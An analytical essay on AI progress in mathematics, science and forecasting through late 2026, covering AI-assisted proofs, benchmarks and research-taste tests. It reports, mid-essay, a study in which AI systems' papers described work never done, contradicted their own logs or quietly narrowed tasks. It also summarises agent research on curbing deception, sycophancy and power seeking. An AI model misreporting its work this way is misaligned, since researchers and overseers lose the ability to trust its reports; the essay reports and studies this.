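Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge gave much more direction than anyone is known to have given the model used on the unit distance problem. In his letter, which thezvi reprints, he says he chose to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and then found the right setting to imitate them in. Claude supplied many of the steps that followed, and near the end it far outpaced him.

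The argument was modeled on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. His method uses repeated zeros to limit the number of points of a certain kind, and more repetition gives a tighter limit. For example, a polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 distinct zeros, but at most four if each is a triple zero, like the zero of (x − 2)³ at x = 2.

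Calculus makes repeated zeros easy to work with, because (x − 2)³ and its first two derivatives all equal zero at x = 2. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly. Alpöge instead used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates some of the effect of a repeated zero. Claude worked out how long the chain should be, suggesting √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, though he added that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else.

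In Gowers's terms, Alpöge gave the opening hints and Claude found much of the rest. An earlier attempt suggests that the hints mattered. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed, though it found a different result and proposed writing it up as a paper. The comparison is loose, because the model may also have improved between the two attempts. But Claude's proposal is a small sign that a model can recognise when an unrequested result is worth reporting.

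Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a result on what he calls the Stepanov determinant, from OpenAI's October release. The proof therefore builds on a rival company's AI mathematics as well as on Stepanov's work.

### Reading the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib groups ran several independent checkers on it. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a wrong argument. The groups also certified that the code states the Riemann hypothesis rather than an easier claim.

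Far less is known about why the proof works. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude developed. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was very excited by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. Maynard also noted that no person fully understood the proof yet.

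Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, expects that a proof people understand would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the current proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that could do this. Alpöge's intuition is that mathematicians will soon simplify it massively, which would also show how much of its length was necessary.

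### Other results from the same autumn

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September OpenAI's agents resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related results the same day and, according to Understanding AI, announced a stronger solution in November.

OpenAI's October release also includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom thezvi quotes, says his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

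Another result in the release is that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) grows no faster than about n^2.25. The previous record was about n^2.37. According to thezvi, nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

### Four thousand problems

Famous successes show what a model can do, but not how often it succeeds. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, according to Leech and colleagues' count of its repository. There are more papers than problems because OpenAI grouped the papers into families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and its success rate depends on what counts as a success.

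| Standard | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported progress | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof at release | about 156 | 4% |

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 papers are a small share of the 722, though errors in the papers without Lean proofs may take longer to find.

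Even 4% of 4,000 serious open problems is extraordinary, especially since OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. But the percentages don't measure the model's general ability. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. A different choice of problems could easily produce a gap that large. The 4% also includes results that received special effort, such as the zeta proof, so the rate for the standard procedure alone must be slightly lower.

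A meaningful success rate would need a list of problems fixed in advance, the same limit on attempts and computing for each, and a report of every failure. OpenAI came closer to this with First Proof, for which experts had set ten problems and everyone knew the number from the start. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company ran a model on all ten. For the October results, OpenAI published neither the computing time for each problem nor most of the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that outsiders need to rerun the model before accepting that a single prompt was enough.

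Someone also has to check that each problem was open. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, replied that the model had found existing papers he didn't know about. Finding those papers was useful, but it doesn't show whether the model can produce a new idea.

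The results also vary in value. Kevin Buzzard read thirty of the October manuscripts in number theory, his area, and found seven relevant, according to Infobae. Litt had noted in May that the best autonomous AI mathematics came from working through whole lists of problems, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

One genuine example is enough to show that models can have creative ideas, so selection does little to weaken that claim. It weakens claims about reliability much more, because a laboratory that wanted a model to prove one particular theorem would care about the other 3,600 or so problems, for which there was no reported result.

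The October results also weaken the reassurance that Gowers took from the unit distance case. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so even if the model was especially good at finding counterexamples in May, it was proving general statements by October.

### Proof and understanding

A common objection is that a proof without an explanation isn't an insight. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, makes a version of this objection in *Slopocalypse*. Like Tao, he regards solved problems as a proxy for understanding, and he argues that OpenAI exploited that proxy by solving as many problems as it could.

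The objection is right about what mathematicians lose if nobody digests the proofs, but it is less convincing as an argument that the models lack insight. Galois's papers contained his idea even though their reviewers couldn't follow them. The unit distance proof is an even clearer counterexample, because a few pages are enough to explain it to readers who have taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry and answered with a "moderated yes". It showed that deep number theory matters there more than they had suspected, but it gave them no powerful new geometric tools.

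The Riemann proof is long partly because its code relies directly only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It has to build all the other theory it uses, including theory that number theorists have known for decades. A program couldn't have found an argument of that size by trying steps at random, so the proof's length isn't evidence of brute force either.

Lean accepts a correct proof whether it rests on one deep idea or ten thousand ordinary ones. To tell them apart, people have to state the main idea briefly and see whether it works elsewhere. The unit distance idea is easy to state briefly, but Sawin found serious obstacles when trying to extend it to two related problems, one about the number of different distances and the other about unit distances in three dimensions. Four other papers in the October release cite the quasi-Riemann result, but a paper can use a theorem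 without using the idea behind it. No one can yet state the main idea of the Riemann proof briefly or test whether it works elsewhere.

### Known ideas in new combinations

So far, the clearest successes connect existing ideas rather than build new bodies of concepts. The unit distance proof links geometry to number theory, and the quasi-Riemann proof reconciles two known methods. According to Scientific American, the key step in an earlier result by Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, called the step both creative and elementary. The magazine credits such results to superhuman patience in fitting pieces together, not to a profound intellectual leap.

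That contrast is slightly overstated. Patience lets a model test many combinations, but the model also has to recognise a promising one and carry it through. Some of the October proofs also changed the approach to the problem. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Researchers had been stuck because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition and instead uses two other new results from the same release.

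The Riemann proof could contain a new theory, and the chain of theta lifts is the most obvious place to look for one. Even then, Alpöge would deserve part of the credit for choosing the analogy that led to it.

### From contests to research

Models reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025. One disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months later, and another helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis six months after that. These two results show that models can solve problems whose answers were not already known. When Patel and Sanderson first discussed olympiad gold in 2023, it was still reasonable to suspect that contest skill would not lead to research results.

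The order of events doesn't show that contest training caused the later success, because developers were also giving the models more computing power, better training and more mathematical literature. But a forecaster who treated the 2025 medals as an early sign of research ability in mathematics would have been right.

OpenAI argued in May that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant ideas should also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. The solved problems can't test this claim, because in every case people had stated the question exactly and the model could work on it without waiting for an experiment.

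## Research ability in the natural sciences and machine learning

The Lean software can check a mathematical proof without a physical experiment. A chemist who proposes a new drug has to make it and test it on cells, then on animals and finally on patients, and most candidates fail at one of these stages. If mathematics and programming benchmarks are a good proxy for scientific ability, the models that settle conjectures should also be good at this slower research. Controlled tests are better evidence of this than reported discoveries, because researchers decide beforehand what counts as success, while companies choose which discoveries to announce.

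### Science questions with known answers

A year ago, models were much better at science questions than at research tasks. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 9.1%, on CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished physics problems at the level of a graduate student's first independent project (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail at complex physics tasks*). A month later, OpenAI released FrontierScience, which has 100 olympiad-style science questions and 60 research tasks that should each take at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks (The Decoder, *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*).

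Models have since become very good at research-level problems that have a definite answer. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run code, answered 98% correctly for less than $3 per problem. CritPt and TheoPhysEval are different tests, but the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 98%.

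The proxy view predicts this. But the TheoPhysEval problems resemble FrontierMath's in two important ways: their answers were already known, and solving them requires no measurements.

OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes MedChemBench, a test that depends on measurements and consists of 99 problems from published medicinal chemistry research. In one problem, the model receives early results for compounds that block PRMT5, a protein studied in cancer research, and must predict how three related compounds will behave. In the real experiments, compound 23 blocked the protein at a lower concentration, but compound 24 entered cells more readily and broke down more slowly.

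GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5% on MedChemBench, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did best at reconstructing molecules and explaining evidence. It did worse at selecting compounds and predicting their properties, the skills a chemist most needs when deciding what to make next. The real results used in the benchmark appear in papers and patents, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

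### Good answers and failed projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu et al., 2025) tested whether models that answer scientific questions well also do good research. Experts in biology, chemistry, materials and physics chose projects they cared about and divided them into 43 recurring tasks, covered by 1,125 questions. Models answered the questions and attempted eight whole projects. In each, the model proposed something such as a molecule or an equation, a computer program evaluated the proposal, and the model used the result to make its next one.

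The best models of 2025 scored between 60% and 75% on the questions, depending on the subject, while GPT-5 scored 86% on the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond. GPT-5's scores also varied widely by task, with 85% on planning how to make a molecule but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum. Longer reasoning had greatly improved mathematics scores, but it soon stopped helping much here. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high added seven points in chemistry and at most two in the other subjects.

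Question scores often predicted how well the projects went. Models that did well on algebra questions, for example, were also good at finding the equations behind a set of data. There were two striking exceptions. In one, the projects went worse than the question scores predicted, and in the other they went better.

In one project, models searched 1.37 million transition metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom) for the one whose electrons an electric field distorts most easily. No model was good at answering questions about such molecules, but three models found the best one within 100 suggestions. A hundred random guesses would have had about a 1 in 13,700 chance of finding it.

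The other exception was retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a desired molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. The models did well on questions about individual reactions but often failed to produce a valid route with several steps, and they didn't beat older specialist programs. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, did better than GPT-5.

Mistakes have different consequences in the two tasks, which probably explains much of this difference. A bad suggestion in the search for a metal complex wastes one attempt, while one invalid step in a synthesis route makes the whole route invalid. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, an eight-step route will be valid only 43% of the time. GPT-5 also proposed longer routes than most of the other models, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Question scores measure how often a model is right, but a project's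 success also depends on how much harm its mistakes do.

### Open problems from national laboratories

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science, according to Inc. Russia. Ten specialists from US national laboratories had set the problems. The systems had powerful computers, internet access, no time limit and up to five restarts per problem.

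None of the 135 resulting papers met all of the specialists' conditions, and 114 failed a check of scientific integrity. Most of these described work the model hadn't done, and some gave figures that contradicted the model's own logs. In 21 cases the model had narrowed the task without saying so. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 papers passing the integrity check, but it was also the judge, so its verdicts may have been biased towards its own work. Scientists who reviewed the verdicts always agreed with them about the direction of the research, but agreed about scientific quality in only around two-thirds of cases.

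Astra's 98% on theoretical physics problems was therefore a very poor guide to how it would do on these. A likely cause is that false claims in a long paper are hard to notice, so training may not have penalised them reliably. A shortage of ideas seems less likely, because Astra didn't need a new idea to report truthfully which simulations it ran. Astra also spent a median of only 1.3 hours on each problem, although it had no time limit. This fits Hong's finding at Epoch AI that models tend to stick with their first attempts.

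### Predicting a paper's main idea

New scientific ideas often combine older ones. Some papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others had linked viscous blood to Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson was the first to connect these findings, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment for the syndrome.

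*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh et al., 2026) tests this kind of step. A model reads summaries of two papers and predicts the main idea of a later paper that built on both. For example, one earlier paper might show that deep neural networks can choose good actions from complicated inputs, and another that a program can improve by playing against itself. The later idea would be AlphaGo, which used neural networks to choose moves and evaluate positions in Go, then improved them through self-play. The test has about 17,000 examples from eight fields, including physics, economics and biology. A second language model rates how close each prediction is to the real idea, from 1 to 10. On a sample of 60, its ratings correlated at 0.76 with those of two doctoral students.

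Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which means its predictions were usually on the right topic but missed the main contribution. Gemini 3 Pro, which had one of the best scores at the time on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, did about the same, so its large advantage in mathematics didn't help it here.

He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with the similarity rating as the reward. The trained model scored about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro. They trained it only on papers about language processing, but it improved in all the other fields too. So skill at combining ideas transferred between subjects, even though skill at mathematics had apparently not produced it.

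The trained model may have partly learned what such judges like. The final judge was a different model from the one used in training, which reduces this risk. Two people who compared 30 pairs of predictions also preferred the trained model's nearly 90% of the time. A more basic limit is that the test rewards ideas people have already had, so a better idea that nobody had thought of would score badly.

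*IdeaTaste* (2026) has the same limit but offers a way to assess it. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models found the topics and general methods that people went on to use, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them rated the AI proposals lowest when no human paper shared the idea, which suggests that most of these ideas were weak rather than neglected.

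### Choosing between research proposals

A laboratory can't pursue every idea, so researchers have to judge proposals before anyone has results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the same researcher scored both proposals, was confident of both scores and put them at least two points apart. The model has to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

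Claude Fable 5 got 60% right, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. That estimate is based on how often scores from researchers outside the discussion favoured the same proposal. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) reports that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model is worse than guessing.

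Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same question. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those 18 pairs, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their scores on these pairs by 17 points. Part of the failure therefore comes from focusing too much on the question in the prompt, which a developer might be able to correct.

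The expert judgements used as the standard are also shaky. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark shows that models' choices differ from experts' quick judgements, but nobody has run the proposed studies to find out whose choices were better.

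Choosing a question and designing a study may also be separate skills. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

It is unclear how well programming scores predict research judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models' SWE-bench Verified scores with their ability to choose between two ways of continuing a long task. The correlation was positive, but its plausible range ran from 0.04 (almost no relationship) to 0.89 (a very strong one). GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified but second at choosing how to continue the task.

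### Automated safety research

Models did far better in AI safety research when they could test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten types of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

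The score is based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If a model gives honest answers 40% of the time and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to do well on several benchmarks at once, so the score is the geometric mean of their results. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and making no progress on one of them gives zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

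Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favored the agents. People submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. Luck doesn't fully explain their result, because the top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, so their early proposals were usually no better, and their advantage came from being able to try again.

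The agents' winning methods were not especially original. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on an earlier paper. An AI judge rated the winning methods about as novel as the human ideas. Out of 100, the agents' methods scored 39 and the human ideas 36 for sycophancy, and 42 and 41 for power seeking. When agents had to propose something more novel, they did, and they scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In longer simulated conversations, the more novel method worked much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

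The study also tested one version of the tool view's claim that people should set the direction. Thirty runs started from a human idea and 30 from one the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. People had still chosen which failures to work on and how to measure them. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes this division of labour as a new situation in science, in which the human role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

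Opus 4.8, the model behind these agents, was no better than chance at TASTE. The two results are compatible because an agent that can test an idea in half an hour doesn't need to predict which one is best. It can pick poorly many times and keep whatever works, which a researcher who has to spend a year on one proposal can't do.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers a much wider range of machine-learning work. It reports that agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates across types of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

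These tasks have the advantage over benchmarks of being real work, but OpenAI's staff choose which ones to give the agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if staff hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if staff have learned which tasks suit an agent.

The difference between 79% and 25% is harder to dismiss, because both kinds of work belong to the same field and code that serves models should be fairly easy to test. Engineers can measure whether it works and how fast it runs, but a quick check evidently isn't enough to make a task easy for an agent.

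### An enzyme system resembling CRISPR

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations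 and that its biology team can't read them.

How much people directed the search is disputed, and this matters more than the use of 950 agents. If a biologist told Claude what sort of gene to look for and where, Claude carried out a large search well, but if Claude decided that for itself, it showed some of the judgement found lacking in the tests above. The Copenhagen team's work suggests that specialists could reach the finding without such a system, though it is also some evidence that the finding is real.

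The databases can show that the genes exist and look like parts of a CRISPR-like system, but biologists would have to establish in a laboratory what the system does. As of early October, nobody knew.

### Proteins designed by a general model

Biologists normally use specialised models to design proteins that attach to a given target, as many drugs do. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models designed proteins for five given targets by reasoning and writing code, and that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding across all five targets in a laboratory test. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

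A success rate of 11% would be terrible for a proof but can be useful in a laboratory. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. In practice, some targets are harder than others. Binding is also only an early requirement for a drug, which must be safe and reach the right part of the body.

This is encouraging for the proxy view, because a general model did work that specialised systems used to do. But specialised models also helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% can't be credited to GPT-6.2 alone. Judging its contribution would require knowing the specialised models' success rate without it on the same targets.

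### A theory of quantum gravity

Physicists have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and straightforward attempts to calculate with both give infinite answers. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint that proposes a new approach, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). He worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens (roughly 3,000 books of text), and OpenAI provided the computing power.

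A person was closely involved throughout in this work, which addresses a problem physicists have worked on for generations. The preprint describes gravity in empty space. It claims finite answers where other calculations give infinities. It also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for the entropy of a black hole, including a correction to that formula.

Any acceptable theory has to pass checks like these, so failing them would have ruled the theory out, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is correct. String theory also reproduces the entropy formula for some black holes, and physicists still don't know whether it describes the real world. The calculations may also contain mistakes, and they have not been verified in Lean.

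OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the perseverance behind the work, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Oppenheim's specific objections deserve more weight than Altman's praise or Woit's dismissal, because Altman has an obvious interest in the result and Woit was already a critic of OpenAI's mathematics.

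### Ease of checking or need for creativity

Models may do worse in science than in mathematics because scientific results are harder to check, or because science needs more creativity. The most original scientific ideas also tend to take the longest to test, which makes these explanations difficult to separate, but three comparisons help to distinguish them.

The first comparison is between the unit distance proof and the national laboratory papers. The proof needed an idea that experts had missed for decades, but mathematicians could check it, and a model succeeded. The papers mostly failed for reasons unrelated to originality, such as describing experiments that had never happened. If a lack of creativity were the main obstacle, one would expect models to do better on the papers than on the proof.

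TASTE and the automated safety researchers give another comparison, with the same model in the same field. Opus 4.8 did badly on TASTE, where it had to choose between two ideas without testing them. It did well as an automated safety researcher, when it could test its ideas, even though that task required it to invent methods. The comparison is imperfect because TASTE measured agreement with people and the other study measured results.

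The third comparison counts against a simple version of the checking explanation. In Song and colleagues' projects, a program quickly evaluated every proposal, yet the models found the best metal complex in one project and failed to plan synthesis routes in another. OpenAI's agents also did poorly at writing code that serves models. Long plans with no room for error, or too little practice at the particular task, are more plausible as the main causes of these failures than a lack of creativity.

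Practice may explain much of why models do better on work that can be checked. A model may be good at physics problems because automatic grading let it practise on so many, and bad at judging proposals because it has had almost no practice. The GIANTS experiment supports this. Judging whether an idea is promising normally takes years, but He-Yueya and colleagues built a quick substitute from existing papers, and a small model trained on it outperformed a much larger one. Such a substitute reflects past opinions, which is a serious drawback if Tao is right that a sensible judge would have backed the wrong theory for decades before Kepler.

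King thinks no one yet knows how a machine could invent concepts that its designers never specified. None of the controlled tests above requires a machine to do this. The problem in Chandrasekaran's preprint comes closest to both requiring new concepts and having no quick way to check the answer, and physicists may take years to decide whether the preprint is right.

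## Forecasts based on progress in mathematics

If an AI's skill at mathematics is an early sign of its general skill, people who took mathematics scores seriously should have made better forecasts of AI progress in other areas. Nobody has scored forecasters on exactly this, but there is a good record of what people expected from AI in mathematics and elsewhere.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his and others' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

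| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
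| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate how scores grow. If a model scores 5% on a new test and its score doubles every six months, it will score 80% after two years. Someone who sees the score rise to 10% in the first six months and expects it to keep rising by five points every six months will predict only 25%.

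Some forecasters predicted progress in mathematics well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected AI to advance quickly. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

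The forecast of a mathematics score was nearly perfect, but forecasts of wider outcomes had large errors, some too high and others too low. Respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

### The odds of a Millennium problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. His forecast was less accurate because he doubted that FrontierMath was a good proxy for mathematical discovery. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

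Other forecasts of mathematical milestones are harder to score because the result depends heavily on the question's wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, reports median odds of about 20% by 2030 among both experts and superforecasters. But a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, at least two years after publication, so the Riemann proof of November 2026 can't count before late 2028.

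Dan Mayland, the superforecaster Reynolds interviewed, gave 2% for 2027 because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. When Reynolds asked whether mathematics benchmarks were a useful guide, Mayland said he didn't know. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. That remark raised Mayland's forecast to twice the panel's median.

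Two later forecasts are easy to confuse. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters interviewed by FRI gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The word "additional" suggests that they answered after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September. Both questions presumably used a looser standard than the Clay Institute's, since its two-year waiting period would have made the chance almost zero.

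The Riemann proof doesn't show that 10% was a bad forecast, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A long run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence of bad forecasting, though Astral Codex Ten notes that AI abilities are correlated, so the misses may amount to one big mistake.

Tao's guess was even looser, with no probability attached. thezvi quotes him as saying, 35 days before the proof, that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050". Understanding AI describes this as speculation about when an AI-assisted proof might come. The remark is still striking because OpenAI had released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis ten days earlier. In March Tao, like Sanderson, had expected a proof to need either new mathematics or a new link between fields, and models have turned out to be good at finding such links.

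According to thezvi, forecasters on Metaculus projected a proof in the 2040s as late as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median forecast of December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. It requires AI to solve a Millennium problem without human help and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the solution, so a proof found jointly with Alpöge wouldn't qualify.

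A few people predicted the proof correctly, but with enough people guessing, some will be right by luck. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. In July 2026 a writer called Myk published a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November, one day after the date of the real announcement. But in the same story the halting problem is solved and Gödel's theorem is overturned the following February, which would require established mathematics to be wrong.

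### Years early and months early

When AI improves at mathematics faster than expected, AI in general may be improving faster than people thought, or mathematics may be easier for AI than people thought. Only a general speed-up would be a reason to expect faster AI progress in law or biology.

Measured in time, the forecasts about mathematics were further off than the forecast about revenue. Scores on FrontierMath came close to Todd's forecast for 2030 more than three years early, and the typical AI researcher was wrong by about 28 years on famous open problems. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026 about five months early. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can't be early by decades, and different people made the forecasts. But it does suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress in general, and underestimated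 it more in mathematics.

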